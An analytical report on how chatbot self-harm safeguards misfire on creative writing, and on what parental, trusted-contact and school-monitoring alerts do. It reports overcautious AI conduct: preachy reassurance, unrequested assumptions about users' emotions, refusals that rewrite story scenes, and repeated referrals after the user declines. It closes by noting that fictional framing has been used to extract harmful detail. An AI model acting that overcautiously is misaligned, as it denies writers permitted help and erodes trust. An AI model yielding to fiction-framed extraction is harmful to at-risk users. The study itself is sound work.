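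Simulated songwriters' lyrics would still be a language model's imitation of what songwriters write. Simulation makes sense for users at risk because it avoids exposing real people in crisis to bad replies. Healthy writers face less danger, so some could be interviewed by a clinician and then test the chatbot with their own unfinished work. They could also report which welfare messages bothered them, which an automated judge can only estimate.

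## What does a false alarm do to the user in the conversation?

When the chatbot tells the songwriter how much pain she is in, she can reply "It's a song" and carry on after a few seconds. But users also report larger harms, including worse writing, a habit of avoiding certain words, and a loss of trust that might stop them from telling a chatbot when they really are in danger. The evidence is strongest for one of the milder harms, feeling talked down to, and weakest for the most serious one.

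Little of the evidence on how false alarms affect users comes from controlled studies of healthy writers. Most comes from public complaints, small studies of people who used chatbots for mental-health support, and research on clinicians' questions and on helpline notices in search engines.

### The backlash against safety routing

Many paying users objected when OpenAI began switching sensitive messages to a different model in September 2025. In *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, Nield found "plenty of threads" about it on Reddit. Users could not turn the switching off and often could not tell when it happened. One complained of "silent overrides" and called the menu for choosing a model "basically UI theater".

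A petition, *Bring Back Full Creative Freedom in ChatGPT*, followed on September 27. Its organizers wrote that they were not asking OpenAI to remove its safeguards. They wanted adults to be able to opt out and ChatGPT to disclose each switch. They warned that writers would lose a creative partner and that emotionally vulnerable users might get "sterile, shallow replies". The petition page shows 3,850 signatures.

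The complaints became more specific when OpenAI invited questions about GPT-5.1 on Reddit. The Decoder reported that the post drew more than 1,200 comments within hours, most of them sharply critical. Users said ChatGPT had switched models when they vented about work, made emotional statements with no suicidal intent, or described fictional violence in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. Some neurodivergent users, who had relied on ChatGPT to organize their thoughts, said it reacted too cautiously to neutral statements.

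These are personal accounts, so they can't show how often routing misfired. Some replies carried a label such as "retried with 5.1 thinking mini", which confirms a switch but not its cause. Satisfied users had little reason to post, and The Decoder noted that the forum attracts unusually engaged and technical people. ChatGPT had an estimated 800 million weekly users that autumn, according to *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025). The petition's signers would be about one in 200,000 of those users, but that isn't a rate of harm, because most users probably never saw the petition.

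Many commenters also wanted GPT-4o back because they found it warmer than GPT-5, so they might have disliked the switch even when the second model answered well.

### Feeling talked down to

Condescension is the best-supported harm, because OpenAI has admitted to a version of it. In March 2026, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's most-used model and said the previous version, GPT-5.2 Instant, could be "overly cautious or preachy", particularly on sensitive topics (*GPT‑5.3 Instant*, 2026). It could also seem overbearing or appear to make "unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The company said the new model would refuse less often, moralize less before answering, and use fewer phrases like "Stop. Take a breath."

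In one of the company's examples, a user asks why they can't find love in San Francisco, and GPT-5.2 Instant begins by telling them that they aren't broken, although they hadn't suggested they were. The songwriter's chatbot made a similar mistake when it replied to a feeling she hadn't said was her own.

OpenAI presented GPT-5.3 Instant's answer as free of this needless reassurance, but at least in this example, the answer only contains less of it. Its first sentence still includes the assurance that the problem usually isn't "because there's something wrong with them", and a later passage adds that this is not a personal failure.

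The fault was in the model's tone generally, not just in creative work. None of the published examples involves suicide, and in the one creative example, a poem about a mailman's last day, neither model showed misplaced concern. OpenAI gave percentages for the reduction in factual errors but not for unwarranted assumptions, so the announcement doesn't show how common those assumptions were or how much the update reduced them.

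Interviews show more clearly why such replies offend people. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental-health support and 21 mental-health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One man had told a chatbot that a single drink now made him tired, though it hadn't when he was young. The chatbot said it couldn't give medical advice and told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one.

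Another participant was thinking about ritual uses of a prayer when the chatbot said it couldn't break curses for her. She found such replies insulting. Neither case was about suicide, but in both the chatbot responded to a request the user hadn't made. Six interviews can show that this happens and how it feels, but they can't show how often it happens.

### Interrupted work and weaker writing

The evidence that false alarms break a writer's concentration is weak and consists mostly of user complaints. Ledrake started one forum thread, *New content filters are crippling creative writting and narrative role-playing*, about filters they had noticed in October 2025. Ledrake wrote that the filters broke the flow of creative work and that game masters lost control of the story mid-session. Another user, who thinks by talking things through, asked how they could do that when "I have to explain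 myself every other sentence".

Most of the thread is about violence and romance, not self-harm, but an interruption probably disrupts a songwriter's work in much the same way whatever the topic. She has to put aside the tune and the half-finished rhyme in her head to explain that she is fine.

The same thread has better examples of weaker creative help, because some users describe what the model wrote. When one user's character was about to pick a lock, ChatGPT said it wouldn't explain how a lock works, then continued the story with the character knocking on the door instead because that was more respectful. The equivalent for the songwriter would be the verse in which her narrator decides to wake up after all.

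It is hard to tell how much of the flatter writing came from safeguards. When OpenAI compared the two mailman poems, it judged that GPT-5.2 Instant's relied more on sentiment and abstraction, although the subject was harmless. A writer who got a similarly vague verse about despair could easily blame a safety filter for the model's usual style. Comparing the same model's verses with and without the safeguard would separate the two causes, but users can't do that.

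One participant in Tang and colleagues' study preferred blunt refusals to gentle redirections because she could tell from a blunt one that something she had typed had set off a safeguard. A redirection hidden in several friendly paragraphs was harder to spot, and she felt that it "pollutes the voice" of the chatbot.

### Avoiding words and losing trust

Some users change what they write to avoid another alarm. For *It happened to be the perfect thing* (2024), Siddals, Torous and Coxon interviewed 19 people who used chatbots for their mental health. A majority said safety guardrails had disrupted what otherwise felt like a sanctuary. One, a 25-year-old American, said a flag "almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". He could not work out why the chatbot had flagged his message, and he avoided such topics from then on.

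Writers in Ledrake's thread describe the same habit. Ledrake complained of having to rephrase constantly to avoid unexplained triggers, and another user advised the others not to use the words "drip" or "wet". A songwriter with this habit might go back to the weaker line, "I don't want to dance at all".

There is moderate evidence that false alarms lead users to censor themselves. People in an interview study and an unrelated forum thread both describe it, and they report what they did as well as how they felt. But the interviews are from 2024 or earlier, and most participants used Pi, a chatbot from Inflection, so the interviews are weak evidence of how often current models cause it.

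A false alarm could plausibly also make users trust the chatbot less. The man the chatbot had sent to a doctor said he no longer knew what it would do with his information, because it no longer seemed to be on his side. Another participant thought of the chatbot as a tool, yet felt "kind of betrayed" when it refused to help during an online argument. This suggests that even someone who uses a chatbot only to find rhymes could take a refusal personally.

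Some users switched to other chatbots. One of Tang and colleagues' participants turned to Gemini after ChatGPT refused her, and people in Ledrake's thread said they had cancelled their subscriptions and moved to Claude or Grok. Switching may do the songwriter little harm. But if the man moves to a service because it has fewer filters, it may also have fewer safeguards.

### Helpline messages that raise distress

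Some people say that helpline messages make them feel worse. *Safety Hotline Messages Triggering Harm Instead of Preventing It*, a user's post, describes a loop in which ChatGPT interrupted the conversation with hotline numbers, which made the user angrier. The user asked OpenAI for a way to turn the prompts off and report misfires. This is a single undated account, and readers can't check whether the alarms were false.

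Ajmani and colleagues found similar reactions among people who really were in crisis. In 2025 they surveyed 53 adults who had turned to a chatbot during a mental-health crisis. One wrote that they grew frustrated because the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline", and went to sleep instead of calling. None of the 53 reported contacting a helpline afterwards, even when the chatbot had consistently referred them to one.

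The rest of the survey is more favourable to chatbots. Of the 53 people, 42 (79%) were satisfied with the conversation, and 60% then did something supported by research, such as using a coping skill, seeking professional care or talking to a friend. Only four said they had turned to the chatbot while actively suicidal, so a suicide helpline may not have suited many of the others. The researchers recruited through the website and newsletter of Mental Health America, a nonprofit, and accepted only people who had used AI in a crisis, which probably skewed the sample towards people who liked it.

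A referral can also feel like a rejection. An 18-year-old in Siddals and colleagues' study said that when a chatbot rejects someone who has shown strong emotion, it seems like losing the "last chance to talk to people". A chatbot kept telling another participant to speak to a professional, though she had already called a crisis line and it hadn't helped. *Suicide-related internet use of mental health patients* cites earlier research in which suicidal people found formal online help too impersonal, and it left some feeling hopeless.

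Reactions can improve with time. One man in Tang and colleagues' study was angry and sad when ChatGPT told him to seek help, but later decided that it "did the right thing". The survey participants also rated the effects of example refusals on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, where 4 is neutral. The average rating was 3.49 for short-term effects and 4.07 for long-term effects. Both were close to neutral, even though the researchers took the examples from news stories and Reddit posts, which were mostly about bad experiences. However, most of the raters were judging other people's conversations, since only 13 of the 32 users had experienced a refusal themselves.

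How much a needless referral upsets someone may also depend on whether the chatbot keeps repeating it. For *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. The simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down each referral up to ten times, then changed the subject to medieval history. One opening line, adapted from Columbia University's screener, was "I wish I could go to sleep and never wake up". In 99.7% of conversations, the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply.

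After that, the chatbots differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending outside help after one refusal, but still asked about the user's safety in every reply to a refusal. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending outside help through all ten refusals in 99% of its conversations. GPT-5.6 Luna still asked about the user's safety in 91% of its replies after the conversation had moved on to castles and medieval food.

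Nepal and colleagues simulated a user who was at risk and never said that the alarm was a mistake. Persistence may be useful with such a user, but a chatbot has more reason to stop when the user says, "It's a song." The tests also used plain statements rather than lyrics and ran without the consumer apps' system prompts. Although they show how long a chatbot can keep treating someone as at risk, they don't show how long it would continue after a songwriter corrected it.

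### Reluctance to disclose real distress

The most serious possibility is that a false alarm causes a missed case later. Suppose the songwriter learns that any mention of not wanting to wake up brings a lecture and a crisis line number. If she becomes suicidal two years later, she might not tell the chatbot.

Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, describe a wider problem they call "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm", the psychological harm that occurs when a chatbot's safety rules suddenly cut off an emotional conversation. They argue that these refusals can make users feel ashamed and rejected, and discourage them from seeking help in future. Their argument draws on attachment theory and on counselling ethics, under which a therapist who ends treatment without a transition has abandoned the client. They present no new data to test this hypothesis.

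A clinician in Tang and colleagues' study described something similar. She said that clients often get upset when she has to act on a suicidal disclosure, and some decide to tell her nothing more because they don't want her to call the police again. Those interventions were much more intrusive than a banner, but the songwriter could still learn from a banner that disclosure has consequences.

Many people choose chatbots because they expect fewer consequences. A third of Ajmani and colleagues' respondents turned to one because they feared other people would judge them, and about a quarter because they didn't want to burden anyone. If a chatbot starts to seem judgmental too, these users may have nowhere else they are willing to talk.

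None of these studies followed users long enough to see whether a false alarm changed what they disclosed later. The closest case is the man who began avoiding topics after a flag. The developers of Ash warned their AI judge in its prompt that false positives damage trust, but they weren't reporting a measurement.

A rough calculation shows why the size of the effect matters. Using Verily's filter and OpenAI's base rate, a million messages produced about 8,000 false alarms and 495 true ones. Suppose each false alarm reaches a different person, 5% of those people later become suicidal, and 2% of that group then stay silent because of the earlier alarm:

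> new missed cases = 8,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 8

Eight new missed cases is a small number compared with the 495 people the filter caught. But at the lower specificity the filter had on harder messages, there were about 141,000 false alarms, and the same assumptions give 141 new missed cases against 491 people caught. The 5% is realistic, since Ajmani and colleagues cite 12.8 million US adults who seriously considered suicide in 2023, or about one in 20. The 2% is invented, and if it were really 10%, the less specific filter would cause more people to be missed than it caught.

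### Does raising the subject of suicide do harm?

Asking about suicide doesn't appear to put the idea into someone's head, and the evidence for this is much stronger than the evidence for any of the harms above. Dazzi, Gribble and colleagues reviewed the published research in *Does asking about suicide and related behaviours induce suicidal ideation?* (2014) and found no study in which asking led to a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts. A later meta-analysis, *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality*, pooled 13 articles and found no significant harm.

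Asking people about suicide may even help slightly. *The benefits and risks of asking research participants* combined 18 studies in which researchers had asked about suicide or shown people related material. Suicidal thoughts fell by 0.13 standard deviations, a small effect, and the reduction was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. The researchers compared the same people before and after, so some participants might have improved anyway.

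Randomized trials avoid that problem. *Asking About Suicide Doesn't Trigger Suicidal Ideation* (Shaughnessy, 2012) summarizes one in primary care, where even six questions about suicide did not make depressed patients more likely to feel that life wasn't worth living. National Elf Service's *Asking preadolescents about suicide does not increase suicidal thoughts* reports that repeated screening did no measurable harm to children aged 8 to 12, with or without a history of suicidal thoughts. That is reassuring for the songwriter, who has no such history and might get the question with every draft.

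However, in *Women's awareness of perinatal mental health conditions*, a study in two regions of India, a minority of women thought that questions about suicidal thoughts could cause distress at a sensitive time. An average effect near zero can include some people who found the question upsetting and others who were relieved by it. Smith (2023), in *Does Suicide Risk Screening…Actually Reduce Suicide?*, summarizes a review in which suicide screening didn't reduce suicidal thoughts or attempts and might have increased attempts, though on very limited evidence. So the case for asking rests more on its apparent safety than on proof that it saves lives.

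### Do helpline prompts help?

Helplines seem to work for people who call them. *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures*, a review, found nine studies of telephone crisis lines, and all of them reported less suicidal distress after the call. Several only compared callers before and after, so some callers might have calmed down on their own. If sending a needless message to 16 songwriters gets one man to call a helpline, many people would find that acceptable.

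Getting a user to call a helpline is difficult. On the website of the Dutch suicide prevention helpline, about 70% of people who take an anonymous self-test report severe suicidal thoughts, but fewer than 10% go on to the contact page. Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024) tried to improve on this in a randomized trial, *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*. All participants had severe suicidal thoughts and little intention of contacting the helpline, and each chose a reason for their reluctance, most often that their problems weren't serious enough. Half then received a short message tailored to that reason, and the others got the standard advice.

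Among the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those who saw the tailored message used the direct link to the helpline, compared with 35.7% of those who saw the standard text, a difference that was not significant. People who saw the tailored message did say they were more likely to call later, and they were slightly more satisfied with the test. The trial by Van der Burgt and colleagues had no group that saw no prompt, so it can't show whether a prompt is better than none. It also doesn't show how a prompt affects someone who doesn't need it.

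Search engines are a closer parallel to the songwriter's case, because people search for suicide-related terms for many reasons, including research and curiosity. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) compared searches on Google and Bing in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan. Google showed helpline notices in all four places, but Bing showed them only in the first two. Later searches about suicide did not differ significantly between the two search engines in any of the four.

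Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that the notices are not associated with harm and that any benefit to people's searches is small. But they measured searches and clicks, so a novelist who was irritated by a notice but continued her research would not have counted as harmed. In *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads*, researchers placed an advertisement on searches for suicide-related terms, and many people engaged with it even though a hotline banner was probably on the same page. The researchers took this to mean that the banner alone is not enough.

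### A clinician's question and a chatbot's assumption

The research on asking is sometimes relevant to what a chatbot does and sometimes not, because a chatbot can raise the subject in several ways:

| What the songwriter receives | What she has to do | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether the lines are about her | Answer it | Clinical and research questions, which have not increased suicidal thoughts |
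| A helpline banner beside her verse | Nothing | Search-engine notices, which Cheng and Yom-Tov did not link to harm |
| A statement that she is in pain | Contradict it | User testimony, and OpenAI's account of GPT-5.2 Instant |
| A helpline number and no verse | Argue, rephrase or leave | Small studies of how users experience refusals |

When a clinician asks about suicide, the patient can say no. A chatbot that tells the songwriter how much pain she is in assumes the answer without asking. The reviews did not test this kind of unprompted sympathy, so a company can't cite them to show that it is harmless. They do provide evidence against the objection that a chatbot could make her suicidal by asking her directly about suicide.

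Patients who come for care and people who agree to join a study can expect personal questions, but the songwriter only asked for help with a verse. The reviews also looked mainly at suicidal thoughts, behaviour and distress. A question could leave all three unchanged and still annoy her, interrupt her work, or lead her to avoid the subject.

A clinician can also repair the damage. The professional whose clients stopped confiding in her said she could hope to rebuild their trust over time, but doubted that an AI could do the same. A chatbot can apologize and write the verse, but it may repeat the mistake in the next conversation if it has no memory of the first.

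How the question is worded also matters, and even clinicians lack good evidence on this. *How to Ask About Suicide?*, an article in a suicide-research journal, accepts that asking does no harm but argues that the best way to ask still needs "an empirical answer". *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* notes earlier findings that doctors' phrasing biases patients' answers. "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" invites the man to say no. "How long have you felt like this?" errs the other way by assuming that the songwriter is describing herself.

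## What happens when a false alarm reaches other people?

Escalation is any step that takes an alarm beyond the chat, such as human review or a message to a parent. The songwriter can close a banner beside her verse without anyone else knowing, but if the company behind the chatbot emails her mother, she has to explain the song to someone who is frightened and hasn't read it. Escalation can also do far more good than a banner, because the man who wrote the same four lines can ignore a phone number more easily than a friend at his door. But a false alert does more harm than an unneeded banner and can't be taken back, so the company needs stronger evidence of risk before sending one.

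### Who hears about it

OpenAI and Meta alert people outside the chat. The table draws on OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT* and its announcement of the Trusted Contact feature for adults, and on Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress in Conversations* (2026).

| | Teenager on ChatGPT | Adult on ChatGPT | Teenager on Meta AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets the alert | A parent or guardian with a linked account | One adult the user has chosen | A parent who uses Instagram's supervision tools |
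| Who checks first | Trained reviewers | Trained reviewers | Human reviewers |
| What the recipient sees | A notice of a self-harm concern and links to help, but no chat | A request to check in, but no chat | An alert and expert advice, but not the full chat |
| What the user can do | Unlink the account, though OpenAI then tells the parent | Name nobody, or remove the contact later | Meta's announcement describes no way to object |

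If the software detects a serious concern, ChatGPT also warns adult users that it may notify their trusted contact, and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. The songwriter could then phone her friend and explain the song before OpenAI's reviewers decide, which they aim to do in under an hour. If the reviewers think the concern is serious, the friend gets a message that the songwriter "may be going through a difficult time", according to Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. The friend can then read in a further note that the songwriter has discussed suicide, which would be badly misleading if she had discussed only a lyric. OpenAI accepts that an alert "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing".

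Reviewers can use context that a filter may lack. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), which is mainly about violence, describes reviewers assessing the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and any pattern of behaviour over time. If self-harm reviewers see as much, an hour of talk about rhyme schemes could convince them that the songwriter's alert was false, but a stranger would have read her unfinished work. Users can appeal against bans, but OpenAI describes no appeal against an alert.

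Meta's reviewers may be less likely to dismiss the alarm if she is a teenager. Four bleak lines with no explanation are highly ambiguous, and when a teenager's intent is ambiguous, Meta will "err on the side of caution" and alert the parent. It accepts that some of these alerts will be needless.

As of November 2026, Google had no way to report Gemini chats to parents, but it appears to be building self-harm alerts (Schenck, 2026, *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm*).

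Anthropic restricts Claude to adults (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents*, 2026), so officially it has no teenage users to report to their parents. Anthropic also says it does not send conversations to helplines, so the songwriter can open the banner's link without worrying that a counsellor has read her verse.

Anthropic's privacy policy lets it share data with law enforcement where it believes this is reasonably necessary to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property", and "any person" could include the user. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from September in which Anthropic's human reviewers reported a Florida woman who had allegedly told Claude she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. Deputies arrested her at home, and she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". The case shows that a private chat can go from a classifier to a reviewer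 to the police within days, but it is poor evidence of what would happen to a songwriter, because the alleged threat was to other people and she didn't call it fiction.

When a government asks for a user's data, Anthropic normally requires a subpoena, a warrant or similar legal process. It makes an exception for emergencies that may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and it might not notify the user in those cases.

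OpenAI has been more reluctant to involve the police when the only person at risk is the user. In September 2025, it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, citing privacy, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*. Its April 2026 policy describes police referrals only for risks to others. Teenagers are an exception. OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2025), wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* that if a user under 18 was having suicidal thoughts, the company would try to contact the parents, and would contact the authorities if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent.

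Meta is building a way to contact emergency services about adults as well as teenagers who talk to Meta AI. It already does this for posts on Facebook and Instagram, and made more than 19,000 referrals in 2025. Meta's *Suicide prevention* page says the resulting wellness checks, in which responders visit the person, have saved lives. Meta's announcement doesn't give the number of visits that were unnecessary.

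### Alerts that never came

The best outside evidence on ChatGPT's parental alerts concerns missed cases. For Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers created more than a dozen teenage accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for a few minutes to an hour, but no parent account got an alert.

The testers did get four alerts from accounts they had used for weeks. One account produced two alerts, three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. Psychiatrists had judged that 541 of its 990 prompts warranted a crisis resource. Another account, with 251 such prompts out of 450, produced two alerts within an hour of testing on the topics concerned. One alert can cover many messages, so these figures don't give a detection rate. But sending no alert after an hour of explicit disclosure is a serious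 failure. Mental-health apps designed for teenagers, which the organization had tested separately, led to a phone call to a parent within 15 minutes.

OpenAI objected that alerts don't work until two accounts have been linked for about three hours. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the delay lets it check the parent's identity so that it doesn't connect a teenager to the wrong adult. Common Sense Media replied that some of its accounts had been linked for longer and still produced no alerts.

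Common Sense Media suspects that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious any one message is. If so, the system could both raise false alarms and miss real risks. ChatGPT is stricter with teenagers' creative requests about suicide, but a 16-year-old who pastes in bleak lyrics every night for a month could still build up the kind of history that leads to an alert. Another 16-year-old, who has used ChatGPT only for homework, might disclose a suicide plan one evening without triggering an alert. The tests checked for missed alerts, so they don't show how often false alarms happen.

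### What schools have found

Schools have used this kind of alert for much longer. Products such as Gaggle and GoGuardian scan what students write and search for on school accounts and devices, and notify staff of possible self-harm or violence. The Knight Institute, which has sued over such monitoring, cites a report that nearly half of American schoolchildren are monitored this way.

Vendors rarely publish false-alarm rates, but journalists obtained one district's records. Gaggle sent schools in Lawrence, Kansas, more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, according to *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025). School officials judged almost two-thirds of the alerts nonissues, and about a quarter of these false alarms, over 200, came from homework.

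That was still a large improvement on keyword matching. The district's older keyword filter had made 546,572 detections since Gaggle's launch, most of them false, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has inundated district*.

Some false alarms closely resemble the songwriter's. A Lawrence official said that some non-urgent alerts were just students writing college essays about struggles they had been through, the same problem the memoirist has. Another student, Natasha Torkzaban, said that Gaggle flagged her for editing a friend's essay because it contained the words "mental health". In Missouri, an administrator arrived at work to find 26 alerts from students researching suicide for a class, according to Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024). Students there also reported a flag on the comedy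 *The Importance of Being Earnest*.

In Vancouver, Washington, the school monitoring software Gaggle flagged over 1,000 documents for suicide and almost 800 for violent threats. Many of these alerts were serious, but the false alarms included a student's essay about consent, according to *Schools use AI to monitor kids, hoping to prevent violence*, Value The Markets' copy of an investigation by the Associated Press and The Seattle Times.

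Schools have good reasons to tolerate these false alarms. WebJosh's *Spying on Student Devices, Schools Aim to Intercept Self-Harm Before It Happens*, a copy of a New York Times report, describes an alert about a girl that her school's head counsellor passed to the police. She had already taken an overdose when a staff member and an officer reached her, and they rushed her to hospital. An on-screen banner might not have helped her. Lawrence officials say that Gaggle has detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. In The Bend Bulletin's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety*, a staff member recalls GoGuardian flagging a student who had searched for "how to die" but was in no danger. She still values the program because other alerts had let her school step in.

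Gaggle itself claims a much larger figure, 5,790 students' lives saved between 2018 and 2023. EFF, a digital-rights group, says that number rests on "shaky metrics" of the company's own design. Counting lives saved requires estimating how many of those students would have died without an alert, which can't be worked out from the number of serious alerts.

The response to an alert can also do harm. In Polk County, Florida, school safety staff received nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years, which led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations, or about one for every seven alerts. Lurye doesn't report how many of these were necessary, and some of the students may have been in great danger. But a lawyer who works on such cases told her that many children remember an involuntary examination as traumatic and damaging.

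The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) argues that identifying students at risk achieves nothing unless a school can then support them, and may trigger a harmful response. The Future of Privacy Forum (2021) adds that students who feel watched may hesitate to look for help on a school device. Student editors in Lawrence write in Best of SNO's *Fighting for our rights* that the monitoring software Gaggle holds back flagged emails, so a student's message asking for help might arrive late.

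### What carries over to chatbots

A chatbot's classifier can make the same kinds of mistakes as a school scanner, such as treating an essay about past struggles as a sign of a current crisis or attributing someone else's words to the user. Companies that plan to alert parents should expect homework to trigger many of their false alarms.

Lawrence's share of false alarms is a poor guide to the share for chatbots. It covers alerts about nudity and violence as well as self-harm, and school officials rather than clinicians decided which ones mattered. A chatbot may also have the songwriter's request for a second verse as context, whereas a scanner might have only the four lines in a document.

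Schools know who their students are, so a counsellor who gets an alert about a poem can find the writer, ask her about it that morning, and watch how she is over the following weeks. Staff are also expected to act on what they learn, which is one reason schools escalate so readily. OpenAI may know little about an adult user beyond an email address and what she has typed, and it has no counsellor who can see her in person. That makes a mistaken alert harder to correct. But unlike a scanner that runs in the background, a chatbot can ask the user a question before anyone else hears about her.

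Users also differ in how far they have consented to these alerts. An adult who names a trusted contact has agreed to the alerts and chosen who gets them. A teenager with a linked account has agreed to less, especially if a parent insisted on the link. *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, by two RAND researchers (Paige and Boudreaux, 2024), says that many parents don't know school monitoring software exists and that students probably have a limited understanding of how schools use it.

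Any company that sends alerts has no control over what the recipient does next, as a case from a Tennessee school shows. Gaggle flagged an offensive joke about killing people that a 13-year-old had typed to her friends, and she was arrested before the morning was over. Her family's lawsuit says she was interrogated and strip-searched. Gaggle's chief executive told Lurye that the school hadn't used the software as intended, which is to let adults step in before a problem reaches the police. But state law required schools to report any threat of mass violence immediately. The case wasn't about self-harm, but a frightened parent who gets a suicide alert might also call the police first.

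### Private drafts

When a person reviews a flagged draft, the writer loses privacy even if the reviewer decides she is fine. A songwriter's first draft may include things she would never sing, and she didn't choose to show them to the reviewer.

Stored alerts can also reach people who were never meant to see them. When reporters asked Vancouver's schools what kind of content Gaggle flagged, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents, according to Newsday. The documents had no password, so anyone with the link could read them. Gaggle has since started requiring a login after 72 hours, but it leaves the links open until then so that emergency contacts, who often get alerts on their phones late at night, can respond quickly. OpenAI reduces this risk by not sending transcripts to parents or trusted contacts, though its reviewers still need to see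 the text.

### Conflict at home

Withholding the transcript protects the songwriter's privacy, but it also hides the evidence that she was writing a song. Suppose she is 16 and her mother gets an email about a prompt that may relate to suicide. The alerts Common Sense Media received didn't give the time of the conversation, so the mother may not be able to tell whether the email is about last night's lyric or something else. The girl can say it was only a song, but to prove it she may have to hand over the whole chat, including a verse about her mother.

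An alert could also endanger a teenager whose parent is abusive, whether or not she is suicidal. One of the teenagers the testers invented was a 14-year-old girl who lived with an abusive father. If a real girl were in that position, the reviewers might not know enough about her father to stop the alert. OpenAI would also tell him if she unlinked her account to protect herself.

### Police at the door

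A chatbot company needs to know where a user is before it can send help. When OpenAI announced in 2025 that it might refer threats against other people to the police, Futurism asked how it would determine users' precise locations. It also asked what would stop "swatters", who make threats in someone else's name so that armed police raid that person's home. Wellness checks carry similar risks, because someone could type a suicide note under another person's name, or officers could go to an old address.

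A mistaken visit can do harm even at the right address. In Fairfield County, Connecticut, monitoring software flagged a 17-year-old girl as being at urgent risk of self-harm because of something she had typed on her school laptop, which came from a poem she had written years earlier. Her parents missed a phone call at around midnight, and fifteen minutes later three officers were at the door asking to see her. Her parents woke her and brought her downstairs for questioning. The officers concluded within a few minutes that it was a false alarm, but the visit left her "profoundly shaken", according to WebJosh's copy of the Times report.

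A second phone call might have spared her the visit, but the girl who had taken an overdose had no time to wait for one. Looking at the text more closely before anyone set out would have caused less delay. If the laptop still held the original poem, a reviewer could have checked its date while someone else was phoning, and might have found that the words were years old.

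## Should creative work be exempt from self-harm checks?

The songwriter might propose a simple rule: if the text is a song or a story, the chatbot should leave its writer alone. That could mean helping with a dark text without treating the request as a warning sign. It could also mean supplying details of a suicide method because a scene calls for them, or hiding a helpline that the chatbot would otherwise have shown. She wants only the help, and the three exemptions would affect the man who means the same lines very differently:

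| What the chatbot would do for creative work | What the songwriter gains | What the man could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Help with the text | Her verse | Little, if the chatbot still offers him support |
| Supply method detail | Nothing, because she didn't ask for any | Possibly his life |
| Hide the helpline | A slightly tidier screen | Perhaps the only mention of help he would see that night |

For adults, the case for helping with the text is strong. The case for the other two exemptions is weak.

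### The argument for exemption

Someone who wants creative work left alone could argue as follows:

1. Adults may write about suicide.
2. Literature and music have always dealt with it.
3. Most people who write about it are in no danger.
4. Self-harm checks interrupt, insult or obstruct these writers.
5. Chatbots should therefore not apply the checks to creative work.

Hardly anyone disputes that adults may write about suicide. Hamlet wonders whether to go on living, Tolstoy's Anna Karenina dies by suicide, and a chatbot that couldn't discuss either would be little use to a literature student. These works show that suicide is a legitimate subject, but not that everyone who writes about it is safe. The singer Chris Cornell, for example, wrote about suicide and later died by suicide.

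Most people who send chatbots dark creative writing are probably in no danger, but there is no good measurement of how many are. OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts covers every kind of message, including requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets. The share of people at risk is presumably higher among those who send a verse about not wanting to wake up. Most of them would be in no danger whether that share was one in 20 or one in 1,000, and it could be either.

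The conclusion doesn't follow from the premises, because a check can be worthwhile even if most of the people it affects are safe. In the earlier example in which one in 20 such writers was at risk, the banner was worth showing to all of them, but the more intrusive response wasn't. The premises support sparing the songwriter a refusal, but not hiding the banner. That result could change with different assumptions about the harm each response causes or prevents, but the fact that most writers are safe is a weaker objection to a check that bothers them less.

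A defender of exemption could also argue that chatbots should respect writers, however many of them are at risk. A chatbot should normally accept an adult's word that her narrator is invented, and if it keeps consoling her, it is treating her as wrong about her own writing. This is a good objection to messages urging her to stay safe, but a weaker one to a helpline link in the corner of the screen, which doesn't imply anything about her.

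### What a creative purpose can't prove

A chatbot cannot confirm why someone wants a text. OpenAI acknowledges in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its models can use only what they observe in the current interaction and rarely know a user's full situation or intent. The songwriter can say she is working on an album, but anyone else can type the same thing.

A rule that exempts verse would exempt the man without his having to lie, because he has written a verse and wants help with it. The person whose last tweets rhymed also put such feelings into a creative form.

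People have also used a fictional purpose to obtain harmful detail from chatbots.

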